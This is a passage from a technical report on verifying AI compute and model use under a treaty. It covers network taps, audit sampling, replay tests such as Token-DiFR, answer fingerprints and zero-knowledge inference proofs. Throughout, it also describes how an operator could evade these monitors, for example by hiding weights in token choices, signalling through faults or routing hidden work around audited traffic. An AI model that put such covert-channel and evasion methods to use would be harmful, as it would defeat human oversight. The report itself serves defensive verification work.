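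The cables need similar precautions. A malicious tap could leak secrets to the verifier through the timing of its light pulses or slight changes in the light. The operator therefore converts the tap's signal to electricity and back into light, and sends it on at times that the tap doesn't control. The verifier has no reason to trust the operator's converter, so a splitter returns a copy of the converter's output to the tap for comparison. The only parts that both sides have to inspect are passive optics. The simplest splitter is two glass fibers fused together, so it has no circuits in which to hide anything.

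The operator might also hide messages in the packets' headers, some of which contain arbitrary numbers. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a device called an active warden overwrites these numbers. Some of the numbers have to be unpredictable to keep out hackers, but whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a random number, and then the two sides reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side can control the result as long as the other chose its number at random.

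The verifier's computer could still leak one bit of information by deliberately giving a wrong result, which would block the verdict, since the missing verdict would itself be a signal. The two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate before they investigate.

### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction p of the records conceals a violation. A randomly chosen record is innocent with probability 1 − p. If the verifier chooses n records independently, all of them are innocent with probability (1 − p)^n, so

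probability of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of records contain violations, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The table shows how this chance changes when violations are rarer.

| Records checked | Violations in 1% of records | In 0.1% | In 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% | 25.9% |

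For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. The verifier therefore needs about 3/p checks for a 95% chance of catching something.

The formula does not include the total number of records. Each check has the same chance p of hitting a violation whether the data center produced a million records or ten billion, so 300 checks are equally informative in either case. Cankaya relies on this to limit the work of auditing the largest operators.

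However, the fraction that matters may shrink as the data center grows. In a data center with 200,000 H100 chips, 1% is 2,000 chips, which could reach the draft treaty's training ceiling of 10^24 operations in about six days. Prohibited uses can take up a much smaller fraction. Cankaya assumes that 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day. If an influence campaign orders 10,000 posts in one day, 3,000 random checks have less than a 0.2% chance of sampling one of them. For a 95% chance, the verifier would need about five million checks. If the campaign ordered 10,000 posts every day for a year, 3,000 checks a day would have about a 47% chance of sampling at least one, and the auditors would still have to recognize what the post was for.

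To catch occasional misuse of an approved model, the verifier would therefore need to run far more checks or focus them on suspicious customers.

The formula also assumes that every check is accurate. If checks miss half of the violations they encounter, 300 checks have only a 78% chance (1 − 0.995^300) of detecting a 1% violation rate, and the verifier needs about 600 to get back to 95%. Larger samples produce more false alarms too. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an audit of 3,000 checks produces about three.

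The verifier also has to choose records at random, so that the operator cannot predict which ones it will check. The commitments help because the verifier chooses only after the tap has fixed the hashes. If the operator deletes a record it wants to hide, the hash remains, and the operator fails the check if it does not produce the plaintext.

Finally, the records have to be complete, because checking more samples can't reveal data sent over a cable without a tap. Radio signals or the power line could also carry data out. Even on a tapped cable, the operator could hide data in the answers by steering the choice among words that the model finds about equally likely. Re-running the answers catches most of this, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that small differences between runs still allow about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. At that rate, an operator that controlled every answer from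 200,000 fully busy chips could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect that more exact re-running could nearly eliminate this hidden capacity. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, which describes a related architecture, treats that capacity as the quantity to limit. The better a permitted computation predicts each recorded token, the less hidden data the token can carry.

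### What a mismatch proves

The strength of the evidence depends on how an audit fails. If the operator can't produce the plaintext, or its hash is wrong, Cankaya counts the challenge as failed. A disk may have broken, but the operator knew it had to keep the data. If the hash is right but re-running gives a different answer, the operator may have used another model or recorded the settings wrongly, or something may have malfunctioned. If the auditing computers disagree with one another, the operator may not be at fault.

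Hardware errors are probably too rare to explain many mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, with rates of up to one and up to thirty per billion hours of a device's operation. Even at the higher rate, 200,000 chips running for a combined 4.8 million hours a day would have only about one error a week. Auditors who check a few thousand requests out of billions would almost never encounter a brief error. An error in the stored weights could corrupt every answer that depends on them, but then the mismatches would cluster on the affected chips and stop once the operator reloaded the weights. These rates don't cover faulty arithmetic, but an operator whose mismatches keep appearing on many chips can't plausibly blame random memory errors. A mistake in the recorded settings is a more plausible explanation, and the auditors can test it by re-running the job with the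 corrected settings.

A cheating operator could also use faults as signals. It can convey about 13 bits by choosing where to break off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine hardware failures a day among 200,000 chips, so an operator that kept to the normal rate could send roughly 1,000 bits a day, which is enough for a short message but far too little for a model's weights.

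A mismatch shows that the declaration does not explain the record, but the verifier still has to find out what the operator did instead. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking the operator for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission like those in arms control. The verifier could then take many more samples from the suspicious chips or organization. If the doubt persists, the auditing environment could release more than a yes or no, and eventually people could inspect the operator's code. In an extreme case, the verifier could ask the operator to switch off some of its chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for ambiguous findings, since an operator might otherwise commit many small violations and offer an excuse for each.

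Each further step in the investigation reveals more of an innocent operator's secrets. Cankaya treats the details of the procedure as a partly political question and leaves them open. The two sides would need to agree on them before the first mismatch, because afterwards one side would want a lenient procedure and the other a strict one.

### Where to place the recorder

Baker and colleagues compare three technical ways of recording a chip's work: certificates signed by the chip, analog sensors and network taps. Certificates would state which code, model and data produced each result. They would give the most detail, but the verifier would have to trust the chip it is checking, and replacing insecure chips could cost more than $100 billion. Analog sensors, such as power meters, are easier to add to existing machines. They help show how much computing took place, but a verifier has to re-run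 the declared work to learn whether it accounts for the total. Taps record the data itself, and the verifier can add them to existing machines and choose suppliers with security in mind.

Baker and colleagues mainly consider taps inside the data center, on the links between servers or even between individual chips. The verifier would use the recorded data to check that the chips ran only the declared code, though nobody has worked out how to do this analysis. These taps could keep only random samples, because a link between servers may carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds.

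Taps at the edge of a group of chips have less traffic to record. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that 256 busy chips send out less than a tenth of a gigabyte of answers a second. Edge traffic also contains the readable requests and answers that a verifier needs to check the use claim, while the links between chips mostly carry intermediate numbers. However, an edge tap does not record a computation whose results stay inside the group. Taps further in, between groups of tightly connected chips, can miss work too. Google's groups can have more than 9,000 chips, so an entire frontier training run could finish within one group without sending traffic through these taps.

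### What it would cost and what exists

Taps at the edge would cost very little. Cankaya calculates the materials for a data center with 200,000 chips, allowing for 100 times as much traffic as the answers alone would produce:

150 processors × $5,000 + 300 optical transceivers × $450 = $885,000.

This is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which Cankaya uses for comparison. Taps inside the data center would cost more, about 0.3–0.5% of that total for the links to storage and 0.2–1.5% for the links between chips.

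The operator also has to store the plaintext. Cankaya and colleagues consider an extreme case in which 100,000 chips generate 200 million tokens a second and wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. A year of this traffic comes to 1,260 petabytes and would require about €22.5 million of hard disks. Sending several tokens together and compressing the data could reduce this by several orders of magnitude.

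Both figures are well below 1% of the data center's cost, which Cankaya considers the ideal limit for the whole system. But they cover only the taps and disks, not the auditing environment, the guards or the shielding against hidden transmitters. The auditing environment may be as small as three racks, but it needs stricter protection than the rest of the building because it handles weights and customer data on computers that the verifier controls. A leak of even a few bits could matter.

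Many of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 specialized network devices to copy and timestamp its traffic in Frankfurt, where regulators need records that traders can't dispute. Engineers have built a fast active warden from a reprogrammable network switch. Arms-control laboratories have built systems that analyze a warhead's radiation in isolation and show inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

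Nobody has built the combined system. A treaty between rivals would probably require a warden with its functions fixed in hardware, and nobody has built one of those either. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of their design in software at about 39 megabits a second, while the 100,000-chip data center they consider would send out about 320,000 megabits a second. They expect specialized hardware to close that gap, and think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. A demonstration would also show what other traffic crosses the edge of a real AI data center. The cost estimate for the taps depends on that traffic, and nobody has published a measurement of it. Cankaya and colleagues still have not settled how the two sides would install their computers in the auditing environment, power them or load new software without giving either side a way in.

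## Re-running a sample to confirm which model produced it

A verifier can audit recorded traffic by re-running a sample of it and comparing the outputs. Even an honest operator often gets different text when it repeats a job with the same model, prompt and settings, so the verifier has to know how much difference is normal.

### Why the same prompt gives different text

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. If the operator records the seed, anyone can repeat the draws.

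The rest comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it gets

100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and 100 + 0.4 again rounds to 100.

If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets

0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

AI chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers at a time and split each sum into pieces that they compute in parallel. How they split it depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests they process together), which changes from moment to moment with demand.

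These differences are tiny, and they change the text only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But once one token changes, the model continues from different text, and the answers diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers.

A verifier can avoid the drift by feeding the recorded prompt and answer into the model together instead of generating a new answer. A single forward pass then gives the model's prediction at every position. Each prediction is based on the recorded text up to that point, so a disagreement at one position doesn't affect the next. This pass is prefill, which processes tokens three to five times as fast as decode, so checking an answer takes less chip time than generating it.

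### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues built a test called Token-DiFR on this idea (the name is short for "divergence from reference"). It suits software that draws tokens by the Gumbel-Max rule, as the widely used program vLLM does. The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The software adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

total = logit + temperature × noise.

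The noise follows a particular distribution, named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, which makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires. The test has five steps:

1. The operator generates an answer with the agreed weights, settings and seed, and records it.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy of the model to get the logits at each position.
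3. The verifier recreates the noise from the seed, adds it to the logits and finds the token with the highest total, which is the token it would have chosen itself.
4. The score for that position is the total of the verifier's token minus the total of the recorded token. It is zero if they are the same token. The verifier caps very large scores, and gives the capped score to any token that the agreed settings rule out.
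5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold, which it has set using honest runs on trusted hardware.

Suppose the answer so far is "The bridge is", the temperature is 1, and the verifier calculates these invented numbers:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| shut | 4.6 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| open | 3.0 | −0.2 | 2.8 |

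The verifier would choose "shut". If the recorded token is also "shut", the score is 0. If it is "closed", the score is 5.4 − 5.3 = 0.1, which slightly different rounding could explain. If it is "open", the score is 2.6, and rounding is a very unlikely explanation. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in 1,000 scored above 0.12.

A simpler test needs no seed and measures only how probable the recorded tokens are under the approved model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting a degraded model's temperature until the average probability matched the expected value. Token-DiFR still caught the degraded model, because very few of the many texts with that average probability follow from a given seed.

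### How well it works

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights on 2,000 prompts. They report that over 98% of tokens matched between operator and verifier. The rate was about 99% for the two smaller models, but it varied more for the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the verifier always re-ran on an H200 chip with vLLM:

| How the operator ran Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tokens that matched |
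|---|---|
| As declared, on the same chip and software | Almost 100% |
| As declared, on an A100 chip | 97% |
| As declared, with other inference software | 95% |
| With the stored results for earlier tokens cut to 8 bits | 96% |
| With the weights cut to 4 bits | 93% |
| With the wrong seed | 85% |

The share of matching tokens is weak evidence by itself. Most tokens match even with the wrong seed, because at most positions one token is far more likely than all the others. A verifier can learn more from the size of the disagreements and from examining more tokens.

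The main test was detecting 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 so that the model costs less to run. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from the degraded model scores worse than a batch from the claimed model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC was 0.53 with one token, 0.98 with 100 and above 0.999 with 300. A verifier that can tolerate only 1% false alarms needs about 1,000 tokens to be as reliable.

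Mismatched hardware made little difference for the two smaller models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only some parts of its network, honest runs on different chips varied so much that Token-DiFR could no longer reliably detect the smallest deviations, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of the declared 1.0. When operator and verifier used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect that difference. The alternative inference software caused disagreements as large as those from the 8-bit shortcut, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest runs that set the threshold. The parties to an agreement would also have to settle which software counts as running the approved model.

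A high score also doesn't show what caused the mismatch. When Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B to the public, two of the higher scores came from companies using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. They also describe a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. During that time, some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. An auditor would have seen large mismatches even though Anthropic was trying to run its model correctly.

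Karvonen and colleagues varied the precision, the seed and the sampling settings, but they did not test replacing the approved model with a lightly fine-tuned copy, which matters for a whitelist. A copy that writes nearly the same text on most prompts would presumably take many more tokens to detect, and one that behaves differently only on rare prompts would pass unless the sample included some of them. The researchers also did not test speculative decoding, a common way to save time in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. They expect their method to work there if the operator also records how each token was produced.

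### Comparing internal values

Output text reveals little about the computation behind it, because different calculations often produce the same token. Even when the tokens match, the activations (the numbers computed inside the network) differ slightly. TOPLOC, an earlier method, has the operator record the values and positions of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. The verifier then runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the activations.

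Karvonen and colleagues propose a more compact record called Activation-DiFR. A layer may produce 4,096 or more activations for each token. The operator and verifier each multiply their own activations by the same random matrix, which reduces them to a few numbers, and the verifier measures the distance between the two results. Such projections roughly preserve the distances between activations. Activation-DiFR needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999, and it used 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

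However, both methods show only that the approved model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. An operator can take an answer from anywhere, run it through the approved model afterwards and record genuine activations. Accordingly, Activation-DiFR did little better than chance at detecting a wrong seed when Karvonen and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms.

How much this matters depends on the operator's motive. A cloud company that secretly serves a cheaper model to save money gains nothing if it also has to run the expensive one, but a government hiding a prohibited model may be willing to pay for both. Against such an operator, the verifier also needs Token-DiFR, because text from another source will not keep matching the choices that the seed has already fixed. The seed therefore has to be on record before the operator generates the answer.

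### What can hide in the remaining freedom

Token-DiFR has to accept some tokens that the verifier would not have chosen, and an operator could use that freedom to send secret data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much data could be sent this way, using the example of a thief who controls a company's inference servers and hides the model's weights in ordinary answers.

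They do not try to guess the thief's method. At each position, they count the tokens that the verifier would accept. A choice among A tokens can carry at most log₂ A bits, so an answer can carry at most

log₂ A₁ + log₂ A₂ + … bits,

with one term for each position. If the verifier would accept only one token, the term is zero. In the experiments, rounding left the choice open at only about 2% of positions. A 500-token answer with two acceptable tokens at ten positions and one everywhere else could hide 10 bits. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and no checks, the same answer could hold about 8,800.

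The measured limit is looser than in this example, partly because the verifier must also tolerate some unusual tokens. The method labeled about 0.1% of correctly drawn tokens as extremely suspicious. To avoid treating all of these as attacks, Rinberg and colleagues added a check on the model's raw scores. If a suspicious token is among the model's eight highest-scoring tokens, the verifier puts it in a milder category, where it counts for at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

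On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this left a thief less than 0.5% of the original capacity for leaking data. A data center that sends out a terabyte of text a day could leak a one-terabyte model in a day if nobody checked, but would need more than 200 days to avoid being flagged. For a 200,000-token vocabulary, 0.5% of capacity is about 0.09 bits per token, close to the 0.1 bits that Cankaya and colleagues assumed in their design for network taps.

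The false-alarm rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 10⁻² (1%) in one place and as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in another. If these are rates per token, a 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms at 1%, while at 0.01% only about one answer in twenty would contain any. An auditor could work with the lower rate much more easily.

The limit also assumes ordinary conversations. A thief who writes the prompts might find some that leave the choice of token open more often, and Rinberg and colleagues consider it an open question how much that would help. They also assume that the log and the verifying computer can be trusted, which is reasonable for a company defending itself against an intruder. When the operator is the suspect, the network taps and the sealed auditing environment have to ensure this.

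### Making the match exact

All these methods treat rounding as noise. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of it is not random at all. A chip that adds the same numbers in the same order always makes the same rounding errors. The results vary because the order varies, and the order follows from facts that an operator can write down:

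- the exact type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the number format actually used;
- how the operator divided the model among its chips, in prefill and in decode;
- the versions of all the software, including any custom code;
- the batch size at each forward pass.

The first four rarely change while a model is in service. The batch size changes more often, but recording it takes only one whole number per forward pass. If a pass mixes prefill and decode, the operator also has to record each request's phase and length. To check the choice of tokens as well as the arithmetic, the verifier also needs the seed and the sampling settings.

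Cankaya ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families in several number formats, typically on texts of 10,000 tokens, using unmodified inference software. When all the listed conditions stayed the same, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit, even on different physical chips of the same type. The exceptions were some models with weights stored as integers, including Kimi-K2-Thinking. Cankaya traced the differences to code that lets several parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. One version of Qwen3-8B gave varying results with such code but identical results with a different routine, so an agreement could require operators to avoid code of this kind.

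If the re-run must match the original exactly, the verifier no longer needs a threshold, because a single differing bit shows that something in the declaration is wrong. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much room an operator has to hide messages, and requiring an exact match removes nearly all of it. However, an honest clerical error, such as declaring the wrong software version, now also causes the check to fail.

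Rounding can also expose undeclared work. If an operator secretly adds requests to a batch, the batch size changes, which can change the rounding in the declared answers. However, some neighboring batch sizes gave identical results, and in prefill the differences disappeared for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some developers also use software designed to give the same result at every batch size, as DeepSeek does for its V4 models, which makes replay easier but means that rounding no longer reveals added requests.

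The verifier would normally need the same type of chip as the operator. To avoid this, Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of an Nvidia chip. For one of the two main kinds of block in the small model Qwen3-4B, the program's results were identical to those of four chip types (the A100, L40, L40S and H100). For the other kind, the attention block, all 71 million compared values matched. Ordinary processors could therefore do the checking, which would help because fast AI chips are too complex for rival governments to trust.

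They would be slow, but audits need only a sample. Cankaya estimates the cost of checking 3,200 requests a day. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, and 6,000 tokens per request, the arithmetic comes to

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or about three large server processors running all day. Imitating the rounding would multiply this by at least ten.

So far, the program handles only models that use all their weights on every token, while most frontier models use only some. Cankaya expects that extending it to those models will require no new kinds of arithmetic. The experiments also covered only inference on Nvidia chips.

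### Replaying declared training

A treaty that permits small training runs needs a way to check them too, especially since power-draw signatures work best on chips that only do inference. A verifier can check training by replaying steps, but each step depends on more than the weights. The verifier also needs the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random-number generator, the current step size and the position in the training data. Together with the weights and the next batch of data, these determine a single correct result for the step.

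Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, designed such a check for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model with LoRA. The company saves the complete training state every few steps and commits to a record of every step before the auditor chooses which steps to check. To check step 35 of a run saved every five steps, the auditor loads the state saved after step 30 and repeats steps 31 to 35.

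On three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly. Xia and colleagues also planted three violations in a 100-step training run: a false report of the model's error, a false report of how much the weights had changed, and a skipped update. A random audit of ten steps caught the false weight change, which was recorded as zero but measured 0.085 in the replay, and the audit stopped there. Separate checks aimed at the other two violations caught them. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

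Xia and colleagues also tried directing the checks toward steps whose reported figures looked unusual. In two cases where the company had changed the step size, this took 49% and 67% less audit time than random checks to reach the same chance of hitting a violation. When the company had skipped updates instead, the figures looked normal and the audit took 38% longer than with random checks. These comparisons relied on knowing where the violations were, which a real auditor would not know. Since the company writes the reports, a verifier facing a determined cheater is probably better off choosing most steps at random.

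Making exact replay possible slows training more than inference, because backward passes more often use code that adds numbers in an unpredictable order, and the code that replaces it is slower. For the 7-billion-weight model, the whole system made training 13% slower with short texts and 50% slower with long ones, and almost all of the slowdown came from the replacement code. The auditor also needs matching chips and software.

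*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who are not allowed to see the weights. It accepts small numerical differences, so the auditor can use different hardware. AFTUNE divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps, and the company commits to the values at the edges of every block. A protected area of an ordinary processor then re-runs the blocks that the customer picks and reveals only whether the results match the committed values. Recording the evidence added 11–36% to the training time of two language models.

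How well this works depends on how much of the run the company altered. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of blocks has an 87% chance of exposing a company that skipped a quarter of the steps. If the company changed a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half of all blocks gives only a 50–75% chance, depending on block size.

The tolerance is a weakness when AFTUNE checks inference. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that Karvonen and colleagues used for their reference runs, normal rounding differences were often as large as the deliberate changes needed to alter a model's output. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend using at least 32-bit numbers for inference. An operator serving millions of people would be reluctant to do that. For training, the 16-bit format was good enough, because harmful changes to the weights were far larger than the rounding differences.

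The runs that Xia and colleagues replayed had at most 300 steps. Frontier training also combines gradients from thousands of chips, and exact replay would require adding them in a fixed order too. Even then, a successful replay would confirm only that the checked steps follow from the sealed records. It would not show how much computing the operator did, since the same chips could have worked on something else between declared steps.

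## Confirming the model from answers, cryptographic proofs or hardware certificates

Replay requires the recorded text, the run's settings and a copy of the approved weights, and few verifiers will have all three. A customer has only its own conversations with the service, and even a regulator with wide legal powers may never obtain a company's weights. Both still have reason to identify the model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, points out that test results for one version are no longer valid once the operator modifies it.

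A verifier who can't replay the work can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, ask the operator for a cryptographic proof, or rely on a certificate signed by the hardware.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

An honest service and a trusted copy of its model rarely give the same answer, but over many answers they should use the same words equally often. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin turned this into a statistical test. The verifier sends the same prompts to the service and the copy, scores how similar each pair of answers is, and calculates

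difference = average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and a pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the copy answers "yes" 50% of the time and the service 70%, the difference is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If both answer "yes" 50% of the time, it is 0. The verifier can compare two sets of answers from the copy to learn how large the difference gets by chance. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights.

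A dishonest provider might recognize the test, because it relies on special sets of prompts, and pass those prompts to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore use ordinary prompts and send each one to the service only once:

1. The verifier gets one answer from the service and many from the copy.
2. It scores every answer by how surprising the copy finds it. At each position, the copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
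3. It calculates the share r of the copy's answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. It repeats this for n prompts and sorts the shares from smallest to largest.

If the service runs the same model, each share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the sorted shares should be spread roughly evenly. The verifier measures the departure from an even spread with

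ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i = 1 to n of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

With four prompts, perfectly evenly spaced shares would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which give ω² = 0.02. Shares of 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 give ω² = 0.94, because the service keeps producing answers that are unusual for the copy. Zhu and colleagues reject the claimed model if a value that high would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. An auditor who tests 100 honest services should therefore expect about five false alarms.

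Zhu and colleagues tried the test on quantized models, fine-tuned models, models with a hidden prompt that weakens their safeguards, and entirely different models. In every setting, it was more likely than the older test to detect the change with the same number of queries. The results cover fine-tuned copies, which Karvonen and colleagues left out.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and in July 2026 Tomáš Bruckner of the Prague University of Economics and Business used this weakness to identify them. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. The most common answer was 47 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 53 for Llama 3.3.

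Bruckner asked 165 models ten questions of this kind, such as naming a random color, a random city or the result of a coin flip, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Each model answered each of the 40 combinations 30 times, or 15 times if it was expensive to use. Collecting the 326,047 answers cost $34.44.

The frequencies of the answers form the model's fingerprint. To compare two sets of frequencies P and Q, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

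JSD = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2,

where H is the entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out the answers are. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two models never give the same answer. For a single question in one language, the median was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

A verifier accepts the claimed model if the average divergence is below a threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more honest claims, and a looser one accepts more false claims. At some point the two error rates are equal, and Bruckner reports this equal error rate:

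| Combinations of question and language | One-word queries | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

These error rates are low enough for choosing which services to examine further, but too high to support an accusation. If 10 of 1,000 services ran the wrong model, a test with a 7.3% error rate would flag about nine of them, along with about 72 services that run the right one.

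The rates are also optimistic for a real audit. The tests of honest claims compared two halves of one collection of answers, whereas an auditor would usually compare answers from two separate deployments. When Bruckner compared the same model at different providers, 10 of 34 pairs differed by more than some pairs of different models do, though the providers may have legitimately quantized or updated the model. The false claims were also fairly easy to spot because about nine in ten involved a model from another family. A lightly fine-tuned copy of an approved model would presumably be harder to catch. Bruckner also had to leave out models whose hidden reasoning can't be switched off.

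### Only the queries the verifier sends

A provider can also tune a substitute to imitate the claimed model's fingerprint. Bruckner replies that a substitute that matches on any everyday question is practically the claimed model, so the provider would save little. That is a reasonable answer if the provider is trying to cut costs, but an operator hiding an unapproved model can more simply answer the public with the approved model and use the other one elsewhere.

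Answer tests can't detect this because they cover only the queries that the verifier sends. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a provider may recognize test queries or mix the answers of two models at random. If 1% of requests go to another model, only two or three answers in a 240-query audit would come from it, too few to change the frequencies noticeably. The company's internal work may never pass through the public service, although Cankaya's whitelist rule would cover it.

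The verifier also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. For open-weight models, it can run one itself. For closed models, Bruckner suggests using the vendor's service as the reference. That helps a customer who suspects a reseller, but not a regulator who suspects the vendor, because the vendor would also be supplying the reference.

### What a proof of a forward pass shows

An operator can use a cryptographic proof to show that an answer follows from particular weights without giving the verifier a copy of them. The operator first publishes a commitment to its weights. For each answer, it then proves that weights matching the commitment produce that answer when run on the given prompt and random seed. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing more about the weights. The prompt and answer need not be secret from the verifier, and most systems include them in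 the statement being proved.

The operator (in this role, the prover) records every intermediate number of the computation and commits to the record. The model's arithmetic becomes a long list of equations that the recorded numbers must satisfy. Let e₁, e₂, … eₙ be the amounts by which the equations fail, all of them zero if the record is correct. Checking them one by one would mean repeating the computation. The check instead uses a random number r and tests whether

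e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + … + eₙrⁿ⁻¹ = 0.

If any error is nonzero, at most n − 1 values of r satisfy this. With a trillion equations and 2^124 possible values of r, a false record would pass less than once in 10^25 attempts. Further random checks let the verifier confirm the sum without reading the whole record. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a more elaborate version of this idea and reports an error of 2^−103 for the whole interactive proof.

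Such a proof can't allow for differences in rounding, so Solberg replaces the model with a slightly different version that uses only integers. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

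An operator who wants to prove its answers therefore has to serve the integer version, because the ordinary version's output would soon differ from the integer version's. For a whitelist, evaluators would also have to test and approve the integer version.

### How fast proofs have become

Karvonen and colleagues report that in 2024 the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights, plus 986 seconds to commit to the weights. They also cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. Newer systems instead prove a single pass over the finished text, which covers the whole answer, as in replay.

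| System | Model | Tokens per proof | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | One forward pass | 803 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT (October 2026) | 13 billion weights | 512 | 131 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion weights, 17 billion used per token | 1,024 | About 9 seconds on average, in batches | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32 billion weights | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | No |

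The rows are not strictly comparable. The figure from *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers only some of the model's operations and leaves out the commitment, which adds about two minutes per billion weights. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per weight and token.

Anthropic and academic collaborators built FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents partly as a tool for verifying compliance with limits on the pace of AI. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), a proof is about 19 megabytes and an ordinary processor can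 check it in about 17 seconds.

Proving an answer still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, so nobody will prove every answer from a large data center. But at FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second, one H100 could prove an audit sample of 3,000 requests with 1,024 tokens each in about eight hours.

The limit on how often a commitment can be used is another reason to prove only a sample of requests. To keep the weights secret, FlashProve can use each commitment for only about 16 million requests, and making a new one takes 39 minutes. In Cankaya's example of 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day, proving every request would use up a commitment in about 80 seconds.

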